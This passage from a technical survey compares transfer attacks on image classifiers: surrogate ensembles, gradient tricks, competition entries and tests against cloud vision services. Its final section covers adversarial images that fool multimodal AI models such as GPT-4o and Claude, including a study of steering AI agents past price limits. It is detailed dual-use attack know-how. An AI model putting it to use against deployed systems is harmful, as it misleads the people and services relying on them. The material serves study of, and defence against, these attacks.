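| Average of all eight | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |

Drawing surrogates at random gave about three-quarters of the improvement from using all 20, with a fifth as many gradient evaluations. The improvement was largest on the vision transformers, which were the target models least like the surrogates.

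The improvement over four fixed surrogates averaged 8.5 percentage points across the eight base attacks. It was 15.8 points with the momentum attack but only 3 with the strongest attack, which already succeeded on 92.9% of images. Drawing models also helped in targeted attacks, which are harder. With three fixed surrogates, a 100-step attack on four adversarially trained targets succeeded on 22.1% of images and took 38.5 minutes. Drawing two of four surrogates at each step raised the success rate to 30.4% and cut the time to 25.7 minutes.

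With only two models per step, the attack's success rate depends on whether it can draw the same model again. Drawing with replacement used about 13 of the 20 models and succeeded on 83.5% of images, while drawing without replacement used all 20 and succeeded on 85.5%. Yang and colleagues also tried an optimised selection, which succeeded on 83.0%, no better than random drawing.

These timings assume that the graphics card holds the whole pool. Twenty models take up about a fifth of the memory of a 24-gigabyte card, but an attacker with less memory has to load models during the attack. Yang and colleagues measured an average loading time of 3.7 seconds per model, so loading four new models at each of the nine later steps adds about 2.2 minutes to the 5.9-minute attack. If the images don't fit in one batch, the attacker may have to repeat this loading for each batch.

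An attacker who cannot download the 20 models still has to train them all.

### More elaborate ways to combine surrogates

Other researchers have tried to get more from a fixed ensemble. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, start from the observation that surrogates' gradients differ greatly. Their method, SVRE, first computes the ensemble's average gradient at the current image. It then makes a series of smaller trial steps, each using one randomly chosen surrogate k and the corrected gradient

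g̃ = ∇Jₖ(x̃) − (∇Jₖ(x) − ḡ)

Here x is the image at the start of the series, x̃ is the image after the trial steps so far, and ḡ is the average gradient at x. The term in brackets is how much surrogate k's gradient initially differed from the average. If the average at one pixel was 2 and surrogate k's gradient was 3, the correction is 1. When that surrogate's gradient later falls to 2.5, SVRE subtracts the correction and uses 1.5. The trial steps therefore follow changes in each surrogate's gradient without carrying over all of the initial differences between surrogates. At the end of the series, SVRE uses the accumulated corrected gradients to take one real step from x.

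The SVRE attack by Xiong and colleagues makes four trial steps per surrogate before each real step. With K surrogates, each real step therefore takes 5K gradient evaluations if the attacker stores the initial gradients and 9K if they recompute them, compared with K for plain averaging. Yang and colleagues found that SVRE took 6.8 times as long as a momentum attack on four fixed models, which is consistent with this range.

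The experiments also included CWA, AdaEA and SMER. AdaEA weights the surrogates by how much each contributes to the attack, while SMER uses small random batches of surrogates and reweights them. Each of these methods used four fixed models. Times are for 1,000 images at a perturbation budget of 16.

| Method | Time (minutes) | Memory (GB) | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, four fixed | 5.4 | 18.4 | 72.6% |
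| Four drawn from 20 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 88.4% |
| CWA | 9.1 | 20.1 | 73.2% |
| SVRE | 36.8 | 15.5 | 79.8% |
| AdaEA | 88.7 | 19.1 | 73.8% |
| SMER | 92.9 | 21.9 | 80.4% |

The memory figure for plain averaging looks too high. Closely related attacks on four models, which store about as much as plain averaging does, used between 14.3 and 14.7 gigabytes, so random drawing probably saves little memory. The comparison also favours random drawing because only that method had access to all 20 models. It shows that using more models can help more than combining four models better, but it doesn't show that random drawing is the better method for someone who has only four.

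The earlier four-surrogate test by Yang and colleagues provides that comparison, though it used other surrogates and partly different targets. Drawing three of the four models at each step matched the 45.2% success rate of plain averaging and took 4.6 minutes instead of 5.4. SVRE reached 56.4% but took 46.4 minutes, and SMER did about as well as SVRE but took 100 minutes. CWA and AdaEA improved on plain averaging by about a percentage point or less. CWA's small gain here is compatible with its success in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who used it for targeted attacks with far larger ensembles.

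### Which models to add

Even at the same ensemble size, the choice of models affects both success rate and computing time. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of four ResNets, four VGG networks, four DenseNets and four dual-path networks with a mixed ensemble containing one of each. On the six targets outside these families, the single-family ensembles had average success rates between 55% and 70%, and the mixed one 72%. The ResNets took 1.8 minutes and reached 66% on these targets, while the dual-path networks took 6.4 minutes and reached 67%. The number of gradient evaluations is therefore only a rough guide to computing time when the surrogates differ in size.

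One surrogate from the target's family can matter more than several others. Earlier experiments showed this when VGG-19 joined an ensemble attacking VGG-16, and Yang and colleagues saw it with vision transformers. Their attacks using three fixed convolutional surrogates fooled the transformer DeiT-B on 58.8% of images. They then added a fourth model and drew surrogates from the enlarged pool.

| Fourth surrogate | Type | Success on DeiT-B | Success on PiT-B |
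|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | Convolutional | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| CaiT-S | Transformer | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Adding CaiT-S to the ensemble raised the attack success rate on DeiT-B by 35 percentage points. If each doubling of the ensemble added ten points, getting the same gain from arbitrary models would take an ensemble more than ten times as large. The logarithmic law describes models chosen at random from a mixed collection, so it is little help in predicting the success of an attacker who can guess what kind of model the target is.

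### Making several surrogates from one

When no pretrained models exist, training the surrogates takes most of the computation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, Li, He and colleagues (not the group behind the 2023 middle-layer attack) avoid training a whole ensemble by saving copies of one network as it learns. They reason that a network first learns features useful for the task in general and later the details of its own training data, so adversarial examples made on earlier copies should transfer better.

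They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data and compared its accuracy on training and validation images. A large gap between the two indicates overfitting. They discarded copies of the model whose validation accuracy was below 60% of its final value and weighted the rest in proportion to e^(−gap). If the gap is in percentage points, a copy with a gap of 2 has about 20 times the weight of one with a gap of 5. They then kept the highest-weighted copies that together made up 98% of the total weight, which left about 40.

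On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of I-FGSM, the 40 copies fooled four convolutional targets on an average of 89.1% of images, compared with 52.4% for an ensemble of two convolutional networks and two small transformers. Against four transformer targets, the ensemble did better, with 37.6% compared with 33.3% for the copies.

The 40 copies took 400 gradient evaluations per image, ten times as many as the ensemble. When Li and colleagues drew only four copies at each step, which matched the ensemble's number of evaluations, success was 82.1% on the convolutional targets and 26.8% on the transformers. The copies therefore beat the ensemble on convolutional targets even without extra gradient evaluations, but this may be partly because half of the ensemble's members were transformers.

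A comparison on CIFAR-10 is more balanced, because all its surrogates and targets were convolutional. The copies succeeded on 99.9% of images, compared with 91.7% for four fully trained surrogates and 98.2% for 40. Training 40 networks takes 200 million gradient evaluations at the earlier estimate of 5 million each, so the copies did slightly better than the large ensemble with a fortieth of the training computation. With only 5,000 training images, which cuts that computation by another factor of ten, the copies still succeeded on 98.4%.

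An attacker needs a second architecture for unfamiliar targets, and saving copies of one model does not provide it. Adding saved copies of a small transformer to those of the ResNet-18 raised success on the transformer targets from 33.3% to 61.8%. This takes two training runs, compared with four for a conventional ensemble of four models.

Bayesian methods similarly build an ensemble by sampling several of the many weight settings that are compatible with a network's training data. LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) also samples variants around a single trained network, by continuing to train it with large steps. In tests by Li and colleagues, who developed a competing method, 40 LGV variants of a ResNet-18 fooled the convolutional ImageNet targets on 85.2% of images and the transformers on 29.1%, close to the results for saved copies. On CIFAR-10, LGV reached only 62.3%, well below even the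 four-model ensemble. The gap between the two datasets suggests that LGV needs careful tuning.

An attacker can vary a trained network without further training by randomly switching off some of its internal units, a method called ghost networks. In the four-surrogate test by Yang and colleagues, this raised the success rate from 45.2% to 53.3% and computing time from 5.4 to 7.2 minutes.

### Varying the image instead of the model

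An attack can also compute gradients on altered versions of the image. One method averages the gradients from several scales, typically the original image and copies with pixel values divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16, and uses the result to change the full-scale image. The rescaled copies only help to choose the perturbation's direction, and its size stays within the same budget. Amplification also multiplies by a factor, but it enlarges the perturbation itself.

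The table compares such methods with four fixed surrogates in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The time in the last row is an estimate based on five times as many gradient evaluations as in the first row.

| Method | Time (minutes) | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 5.4 | 72.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.5 | 86.5% |
| Five rescaled copies | 27.3 | 74.9% |
| Variance tuning (20 nearby images) | 113.7 | 85.9% |
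| Penalised gradient norm (20 nearby images) | 193.9 | 92.9% |
| Momentum only, all 20 surrogates | about 27 | 93.2% |

Random resizing and padding uses one altered image per step, so it adds almost no computing time, and it nearly matched the result of drawing from 20 models. Combining the two gave a success rate of 90.6%. The five rescaled copies took about as long as running all 20 surrogates but raised the success rate by only 2.3 percentage points, while the surrogates raised it by more than 20 points. Penalising the gradient norm, which favours flat regions of the loss, did almost as well as the full ensemble but took seven times as long.

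The rescaled copies did much better in the other four-surrogate test, raising success from 45.2% to 69.4%. They may help most when the surrogates transfer poorly to begin with. Even in this test, random resizing reached 64.8% in a fifth of the time, and was faster and more successful than SVRE.

### Replacing models with queries

An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to decide how much weight to give each surrogate. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) searches for these weights one surrogate at a time. With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05. The attack takes ten PGD steps to lower the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses for the chosen label, then submits the result to the target. If it fails, the attack picks one surrogate and computes two new perturbations, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one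 with it lowered by 0.005. It queries the target with both, keeps the weights that gave the lower loss, and moves on to the next surrogate.

The search has 20 dimensions, compared with more than 100,000 for a search over individual pixels. In targeted attacks on VGG-19 with a perturbation budget of 16, the first query succeeded on 54% of images, and success reached 96% within 50 queries, using an average of three queries per image. Attacks on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 averaged 1.8 queries and succeeded on more than 99% of images. With ten surrogates instead of 20, the attack reached 98% success on DenseNet-121 after enough queries. With four, the success rate was lower but rose steeply with the number of queries, so more queries can partly make up for a smaller ensemble.

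Under the straight-line model, better weights should help because they align the combined gradient more closely with the target's. Suppose that 20 surrogates have orthogonal gradients of equal length, and that one has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient while the others have 0.02. Equal weights give an alignment of 0.107. Weights proportional to the cosines are best and give 0.133, which has the same effect as making the equal-weight perturbation 24% larger.

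However, a few weight changes of 0.005 leave the weights far from those best values, so the rapid rise in success probably has another cause as well. The published procedure appears to start each new perturbation from the previous one, which gives the attack another ten optimisation steps per query. Running the same number of steps with equal weights would show how much of the rise comes from the extra optimisation, but Cai and colleagues do not report such a test. They also computed the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, as an attacker with full access could, and this worked no better than changing one weight at a time.

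The search needs the target's scores for each label. For targets that return only a label, Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the sequence of perturbations and tried them one by one on the real target. This eventually fooled five of six targets on almost every image. Success against the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L-16, rose from 18% to 63%. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer, so this result also shows that adding surrogates from other model families has limited benefit.

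Each query requires computing a new perturbation, which took 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with 20. An average attack on VGG-19 with 20 surrogates therefore takes about 54 seconds per image, and one that uses all 50 queries takes 15 minutes. An attacker could instead use three queries to try three amplification factors on a finished perturbation, without computing any new gradients. This would change the image more, whereas the surrogate search keeps the perturbation within the original budget.

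### The price that amplification has to beat

Yang and colleagues timed a momentum attack with four fixed surrogates at about 0.32 seconds per image, and running all 20 would take about 1.6 seconds. Amplifying a four-surrogate perturbation instead of running the full ensemble therefore saves about 1.3 seconds per image. Drawing four of the 20 surrogates at each step takes 0.35 seconds, so amplification saves only 0.03 seconds per image over this method, or half a minute for 1,000 images.

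Amplification saves only half a minute of computing and could require a much larger perturbation. If drawing from the pool were as effective as averaging 18 models, the mean number it uses, the straight-line formula with a cosine of 0.006 implies that a four-surrogate perturbation would have to grow from a budget of 16 to about 33 to match it. Random drawing does not quite match full averaging in practice, so the necessary increase is probably smaller. But even a much smaller increase would outweigh the time saved.

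Amplification saves more computation when the attacker has finished adversarial examples but no longer has the surrogates, or has only one model and lacks the compute to train others. Its advantage in the second case is smaller if the attacker trained the model, because checkpoints saved during training can serve as extra surrogates and require only storage. An attacker who downloads a single finished network has no such checkpoints, but can still use random resizing to improve the perturbation's direction with almost no extra computation.

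## Competitions with fixed limits on time and perturbation

An attacker with no deadline can choose freely between more computing and a larger perturbation, but two research contests limited both. The 2017 contest allowed small perturbations and a fair amount of time, while the 2018 contest allowed larger perturbations but much less time. The winners of the 2018 untargeted track doubled the output of a network trained in advance instead of running a gradient attack on each image.

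### How the 2017 winners used their time

Google Brain organised the first contest for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs and every defence on the resulting images. An attack's score was its average success rate across the defences.

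The organisers fed the photographs to each attack in batches of 100. For each batch, they drew an L∞ limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random and gave the attack 500 seconds. Images not processed by then earned no points. The organisers also clipped every finished image to the limit, so enlarging a perturbation beyond it gained nothing.

Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with their momentum attack. In the untargeted track, they ran ten steps on eight surrogates, or 80 gradient evaluations per image. A batch took a median of 423 seconds, which left time for roughly one more step or one more surrogate. In their own tests, success on unseen networks held steady as the number of steps approached ten, so they had little reason to drop surrogates to make time for more steps.

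Four of the eight surrogates were adversarially trained networks, which many defenders were likely to use. Such networks are hard to fool if the attacker leaves them out of the ensemble. When Dong and colleagues held one out and attacked six other networks for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 16, only 23% to 40% of the examples fooled it.

They divided the time differently in the targeted track, where they saw no transfer to unseen models. They ran 40 steps on two surrogates if the perturbation limit was below 8, and 20 steps on five surrogates otherwise. This took 80 or 100 gradient evaluations, about as many as in the untargeted track. They still scored 40%, probably because many of the defences contained the networks they had attacked.

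Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both tracks, dropped undefended surrogates from later steps of the attack and spent the time on adversarially trained ones, because the undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps and the others took longer. In the 2018 contest, Liu, Zhang and Yu (*CAAD 2018*, 2018) similarly left out a surrogate once its loss was small enough, and came fifth in the targeted track.

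The table compares some of the untargeted attacks from 2017. Its last column gives each attack's success rate against whichever defence resisted it best.

| Untargeted attack | Median time per 100 images | Average success | Lowest success on any defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: momentum, eight surrogates, ten steps | 423 s | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2nd: surrogates vary by step | 421 s | 77.7% | 34.1% |
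| 4th: network trained to produce perturbations | 76 s | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| Organisers' baseline: FGSM | 17 s | 34.6% | 1.7% |

### Training a network to produce perturbations

The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, finished within 1.3 percentage points of the winners in less than a fifth of the time. They had trained a neural network to turn an image into an adversarial example, an approach described in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). During training, this generator alters an image and several fixed classifiers (eight in iwiwi's case) label the result. Backpropagation through the classifiers then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifiers' losses. After training, the generator can attack new images without repeated gradient steps.

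The code in Team iwiwi's *nips17 adversarial attack* computes the gradient of one classifier and gives it to a large generator network as a hint. Akiba, in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, attributes the team's speed to using only forward passes, which is almost right but leaves out this gradient computation. Because of the gradient computation and the generator's size, the attack took more than four times as long as FGSM, although researchers often describe generators as faster than FGSM.

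Training the generator took 128 graphics cards, but Akiba does not give the duration. The generator saved about 3.5 seconds per image compared with the winning attack. If training took one day, the generator would have had to process about 3.2 million images to recover that time (ignoring differences between the cards), and the contest used 5,000. The generator was competitive because the rules counted only the time spent on each image, not the training.

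Team iwiwi's generator produced 13 separate perturbations for each image, one for every whole-number limit from 4 to 16. The simplest design would produce one perturbation with values between −1 and 1 and multiply it by the limit. The team rejected this because the generator could not then adapt its output to the limit. They did not report how much worse the simplest design was.

### Less time and larger perturbations in 2018

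GeekPwn, a hacking contest, ran the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) in 2018 and announced the final results in October (GeekPwn, 2018). The perturbation limit was 32 for every image, compared with an average of 10 in 2017. The time limit was 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, which reduced the time per image from five seconds to one.

In theory, the larger limit helped a great deal. With a cosine of 0.006 between the models' gradients, the straight-line formula implies that doubling a perturbation from 16 to 32 has the same effect as increasing the number of surrogates from eight to about 37, though the formula is doubtful for perturbations this large. Nobody could have run 37 surrogates for more than a step or two in one second.

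Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks, describe their method in *CAAD 2018* (a separate report with the same main title). They started from the program that won in 2017 and kept its eight surrogates, because they considered ensemble size more important than the number of steps for untargeted transfer. They cut the steps from ten to seven. This 30% cut was enough, although the time allowed per image had fallen by 80%, because the organisers had switched to a faster graphics card. At the new perturbation limit, this attack placed seventh in a development round.

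Sharma and colleagues then switched to a generator trained for perturbations of up to 16 and doubled its output. It was probably the network released by team iwiwi, since Sharma and colleagues describe the same training with eight classifiers and the same tendency to make classifiers predict "jigsaw puzzle". If so, team iwiwi had already done the training.

The doubled output won the untargeted track. The table gives the share of 1,000 development images that various classifiers and defences got wrong.

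| Classifier or defence | Unchanged images | Momentum attack, seven steps | Doubled generator output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet, undefended | 1.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Guided denoiser, 1st in 2017 | 1.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding, 2nd in 2017 | 2.9% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Two-bit defence | 10.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Random removal of pixels | 22.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

Only the NASNet row is a clean test of transfer, because the surrogates included two of the guided denoiser's four networks and the single network behind the random resizing defence. The table omits the defence that won CAAD 2018. According to *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020), that defence combined a new network architecture with improved adversarial training and finished far ahead of the runner-up.

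### A defence designed around the limit

Sharma and colleagues designed the two-bit defence for the same contest. A computer stores a pixel value from 0 to 255 in eight bits. Keeping only the top two divides the range into four bands of 64 levels and discards a pixel's position within its band. Contestants knew in advance that no value would change by more than 32, so Sharma and colleagues reasoned that dropping the other six bits would remove the perturbation. Five publicly released adversarially trained networks then classified the resulting image.

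The reasoning is only partly right. If an attack raises a pixel from 70 to 102, it stays in the band from 64 to 127 and the defence removes the change. But if the attack raises a pixel from 100 to 132, it moves into the next band, and the defence turns a change of 32 into one of 64. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range and each changes by the full 32, three in eight move to another band. The defence still did better than the 2017 winners against the momentum attack, but it made more errors on unchanged images.

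The defence classified only 2% of the images correctly against the doubled generator output. Adding mild random noise raised this to 23.8%. Sharma and colleagues then changed the defence to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", which raised accuracy to 42.0%. They acknowledge that this was possible only because they knew the attack perfectly. The modified defence came third in the defence track. The last improvement points to a weakness of this generator, which pushes very different images towards the same wrong label, a pattern defenders can look for.

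### How much the doubling contributed

The comparison with the momentum attack does not isolate the effect of doubling. Sharma and colleagues attribute the generator's advantage to its training, which allowed far more optimisation than seven steps per image. They report no results for the generator's original output at size 16 or for a generator trained at size 32. They also do not report doubling a momentum perturbation of size 16, which would be the simplest test of amplification under these rules.

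Generators also took second and third place in the untargeted track, both by Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) in *CAAD 2018* (Xiaoyi Dong, not the Yinpeng Dong behind the momentum attack). They trained one generator against Inception v3 alone at a budget of 16, adding random noise to its output during training. Without any doubling, it fooled seven unseen networks on an average of 90% of images, compared with 31% for a ten-step momentum attack on the same surrogate.

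Against one of those networks, Inception ResNet v2, the generator's success rose from 93% at a budget of 16 to about 99% at 32. Doubling the budget added little because success was already high. Two adversarially trained networks left more room for improvement, with success rates of 80% and 83% at 16, but Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues give no figures for them at 32.

In the same experiment, the generator did better than the momentum attack only at perturbation budgets above 8. The 2018 rules therefore favoured generators by allowing larger perturbations and leaving little time for gradient steps. Their advantage also depended on the defence. Enlarging, shrinking and restoring the images before classification cut the generator's success on Inception ResNet v2 from 93% to 34%, although the momentum attack still did worse, at 25%.

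The contest ranking is a rough comparison of doubling an existing generator's output with training a new generator. Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues trained theirs against ten classifiers, presumably at the contest limit of 32, and finished behind the winners, who doubled their generator's output. This suggests that doubling did not seriously disadvantage the winners. But the generators also differed in architecture, training method and computing power, and neither team published its contest score, so the margin is unknown. Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues also avoided some retraining because it was slow: in their study of perturbation size, they trained generators at only four sizes and clipped the outputs to get the sizes in between.

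Doubling the perturbation probably mattered most against defences built for smaller ones. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes training the 2017 winner on 14 kinds of attack, all with a budget of 16, so a perturbation of 32 was twice as large as any it had been trained to remove. With the two-bit defence, changing every pixel value by 16 would move three in sixteen to another band, half as many as changing every value by 32.

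### Why the winners did not amplify in the targeted track

Sharma and colleagues argue that a larger perturbation is better when any wrong label will do, but that a targeted perturbation needs careful construction to produce the chosen label. They did not double a generator's output here, partly because they could not find a well-trained targeted generator and lacked the resources to train one.

They improved the gradient attack instead. At each step, they blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. They also randomly resized and padded the image. The table gives targeted success rates on the development images.

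| Attack | Steps | NASNet | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 0.12% | 0% |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 0.52% | 0% |
| Random resizing | 10 | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| Random resizing | 100 | 42.5% | 16.2% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 | 71.5% | 68.9% |
| Blurred gradient | 10 | 29.6% | 62.9% |
| Blurred gradient and random resizing | 10 | 45.9% | 62.0% |

The ordinary momentum attack still failed to transfer, even though the perturbation limit was twice the highest limit in 2017. Running it for a hundred times as many steps made almost no difference. Blurring worked within ten steps, the most that Sharma and colleagues could run within the time limit, but they could not explain why it was so effective.

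In the contest, the winners of the targeted track attacked five adversarially trained networks and left out Inception v3, which they thought few defenders would use. They applied random resizing at only about half the steps, to keep success on the surrogates high. A larger perturbation limit had not made up for a poor direction, but they found a better direction without adding models or steps.

### A later contest that scored perturbation size

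The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NIPS 2018 limited computing but not perturbation size. According to AIcrowd's *challenge rules*, an attack had 900 seconds for ten images and could query the target up to 1,000 times per image. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018* explains that attacks with smaller average perturbations scored better. Enlarging a perturbation that already worked would therefore have worsened the score. Enlarging one that failed could have improved the score if it made the attack succeed, because the organisers recorded a worst-case perturbation for failed attacks.

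## Tests on deployed systems and the choices of real attackers

The contestants of 2017 and 2018 used the same list of labels as the defences they attacked, and they could guess which networks many defenders would use. Companies that sell image recognition reveal much less. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial examples on four such services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition (Amazon), Aliyun (Alibaba) and Baidu Cloud. They combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth and training. This gave 180 settings, each applied to 200 photographs, for a total of 36,000 adversarial examples. Each example came from a single surrogate, so the results are relevant to perturbation size but cannot show what an ensemble would have added.

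### What counts as fooling a service

In most laboratory tests, the surrogate and target models use the same list of labels, and each returns one label per image. A cloud service returns several labels from a much longer list, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). None of these is wrong, but a test that checked only the first label would record an error on an unaltered image.

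Mao and colleagues went through each service's labels for the original photographs and listed by hand the ones they would accept for each class. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, because those two give many of their labels low scores. They counted an adversarial example as misclassified if no accepted label for its original class remained above the threshold, and as matched if the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. An altered photograph of a baseball that is labelled both "baseball" and "gun" could be matched without being misclassified.

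Under these definitions, if "baseball" is the only accepted label and its confidence drops from 52% to 48%, the image counts as misclassified by AWS even if no other label replaces it. The rate also includes any photographs that the service fails to recognise even before they are altered. Every attack used the same photographs, so comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the absolute rates. Mao and colleagues also advise against ranking the services.

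The first two columns of figures are averages over all nine attacks with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Three services offer a second task, telling men from women in photographs of faces, and their average error rates on it were between 3% and 12%.

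### Size, steps and confidence on the cloud services

The misclassification rate rose with the L2 norm of the perturbations (correlation above 0.8). Its correlation with the L∞ norm was at most 0.41, and became slightly negative (between −0.04 and −0.07) when Mao and colleagues controlled for the L2 norm.

The weak correlation for the L∞ norm does not show that a larger L∞ budget would be useless. Five of the nine attacks used the same budget of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale, so the norm hardly varied among them and could not correlate strongly with anything. The result does show that the L∞ norm alone is a poor description of a perturbation. Changing every pixel value by 16 gives the same L∞ norm as changing a sixteenth of them by 16, but four times the L2 norm. Two of the minimum-norm attacks in the study produced perturbations of the second kind, with a large L∞ norm and a small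 L2 norm, and these rarely transferred.

One-step attacks did better than iterative ones. With ResNet surrogates, the misclassification rate for FGSM was 7 percentage points higher than for ten-step PGD, which uses ten times as many gradient evaluations, and 12 points higher than for DeepFool. With VGG surrogates, FGSM led PGD by 15 points. Mao and colleagues think the iterative attacks use too much information specific to the surrogate. Dong and colleagues explained the poor transfer of I-FGSM in the same way.

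Perturbation size may also be part of the reason. FGSM's perturbations have the largest L2 norm that the budget allows, whereas some PGD steps undo earlier ones and leave pixels short of the limit. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because a variant of FGSM that adds random noise before its single gradient step did no better than PGD. FGSM and PGD were also about equally good at making a service return the same wrong label as the surrogate, so FGSM's advantage was only in removing the correct label. The nine attacks did not include the momentum attack, which worked better with ten steps than with one in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

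Only one of the tests changed the L2 norm deliberately. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, without using a gradient, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The four services misclassified the resulting images 29% of the time on average. The coefficients of their regression imply a rate of about 21% for FGSM with ResNet surrogates, although its perturbations are just as large in both the L2 and L∞ norms.

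This does not mean that random noise is a better attack than FGSM. If Mao and colleagues submitted only the patterns that had fooled the surrogate, as their description suggests, they probably selected photographs that are easy to misclassify. Elsewhere in the study, they found that examples transfer better when made from photographs the surrogate already gets wrong. But the test suggests that at a size of 25, disturbance alone causes many of the errors. Anyone who reports that an amplified perturbation of this size fooled a service should also report how often random noise of the same size did, as Szegedy and colleagues did with their digits.

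The study also casts doubt on whether raising confidence strengthens an attack. An attack by Carlini and Wagner lets its user set a minimum gap, κ, between the surrogate's logit for the wrong label and the next highest logit. When Mao and colleagues raised κ from 60 to 200 for one surrogate, the attack produced about a quarter fewer examples within its iteration limit, and those it did produce were no more successful against AWS. Across all the attacks, a larger logit gap was not reliably associated with better transfer (p = 0.30), but a larger gap between the two labels' probabilities was (p = 0.002).

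The softmax function makes this less surprising. With two leading labels, a logit gap of 5 already gives probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. At a gap of 60, the second probability is effectively zero, so increasing the gap to 200 makes no practical difference. Logit gaps also depend on the scale of a network's outputs. Doubling every logit doubles κ but changes none of the network's decisions.

The choice of attack mattered much more than the choice of surrogate. In the regression, the service and the surrogate's training together accounted for 66% of the variation in the misclassification rate. Adding the attack raised this to 90%, and adding the surrogate's depth changed nothing. Among the VGG networks, however, VGG-16 did about 8 percentage points better than VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, which an attacker with no access to the service would have had little reason to expect.

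The findings give some indirect support for amplification. DeepFool's small perturbations were among the least successful, but they differ from FGSM's in direction as well as size, so a correlation across examples from different attacks can't separate the effects of size and direction. Testing amplification would require submitting copies of the same examples with enlarged perturbations, along with examples generated from ensembles for comparison.

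### Multimodal models

Most recent tests on commercial systems target multimodal models, which accept images and text and answer in text. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks that get AI agents past price limits, varied the number of surrogates used against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two surrogates used separately had success rates of 13% and 16%. Using both together raised the rate to 41%, adding a third raised it to 43%, and adding a fourth raised it to 45%.

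Under the logarithmic law that Liu and colleagues found for image classifiers, going from two surrogates to four should help as much as going from one to two. Here the first doubling gained about 26 percentage points and the second only 4. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* attributes the early plateau to shared features among models built on CLIP encoders, and holds that two strong surrogates are enough to capture them. In another test, its examples fooled a CLIP encoder 82% of the time but three other encoders only 39% to 52% of the time. The paper describes all these values as rounded and only descriptive, so the gains of 2 points are weak evidence, but the jump from one surrogate to two is too large to dismiss.

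Three other papers from 2026 cover newer models and keep the perturbation budget at 16 in their main experiments. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes GPT-5 among its targets. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses five surrogates and 300 steps to attack 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, and reports better transfer than seven earlier attacks.

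In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP encoders and the same number of steps to attack 15 models from seven companies. Each attack tries to make the model see one image as a second, unrelated image. The model describes both images, GPT-4o rates how similar the descriptions are, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The new attack's success rate was 12.3 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack on Claude Opus 4.6, and 10.0 points higher on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

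Yuan and colleagues ran that earlier attack without the extra images it normally uses, so their lead over the full version may be smaller. But all the attacks had the same perturbation budget and number of steps, so the improvement cannot come from larger perturbations. Part of their method weakens the fine-grained components of the gradient, as the winners of the 2018 targeted track had done by blurring it.

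The clearest figures on perturbation size come from older models. Liu and colleagues tested their 12-encoder attack on six commercial models and the three downloadable ones. The table shows the share of images for which the model's description mentioned the chosen label, at budgets of 8 and 16.

| Model | "Cat" at 8 | "Cat" at 16 | "Car" at 8 | "Car" at 16 | Five labels at 8 | Five labels at 16 |
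|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 99% | 22% | 52% | 47% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 99% | 23% | 55% | 50% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 91% | 18% | 42% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 92% | 16% | 50% | 32% | 78% |
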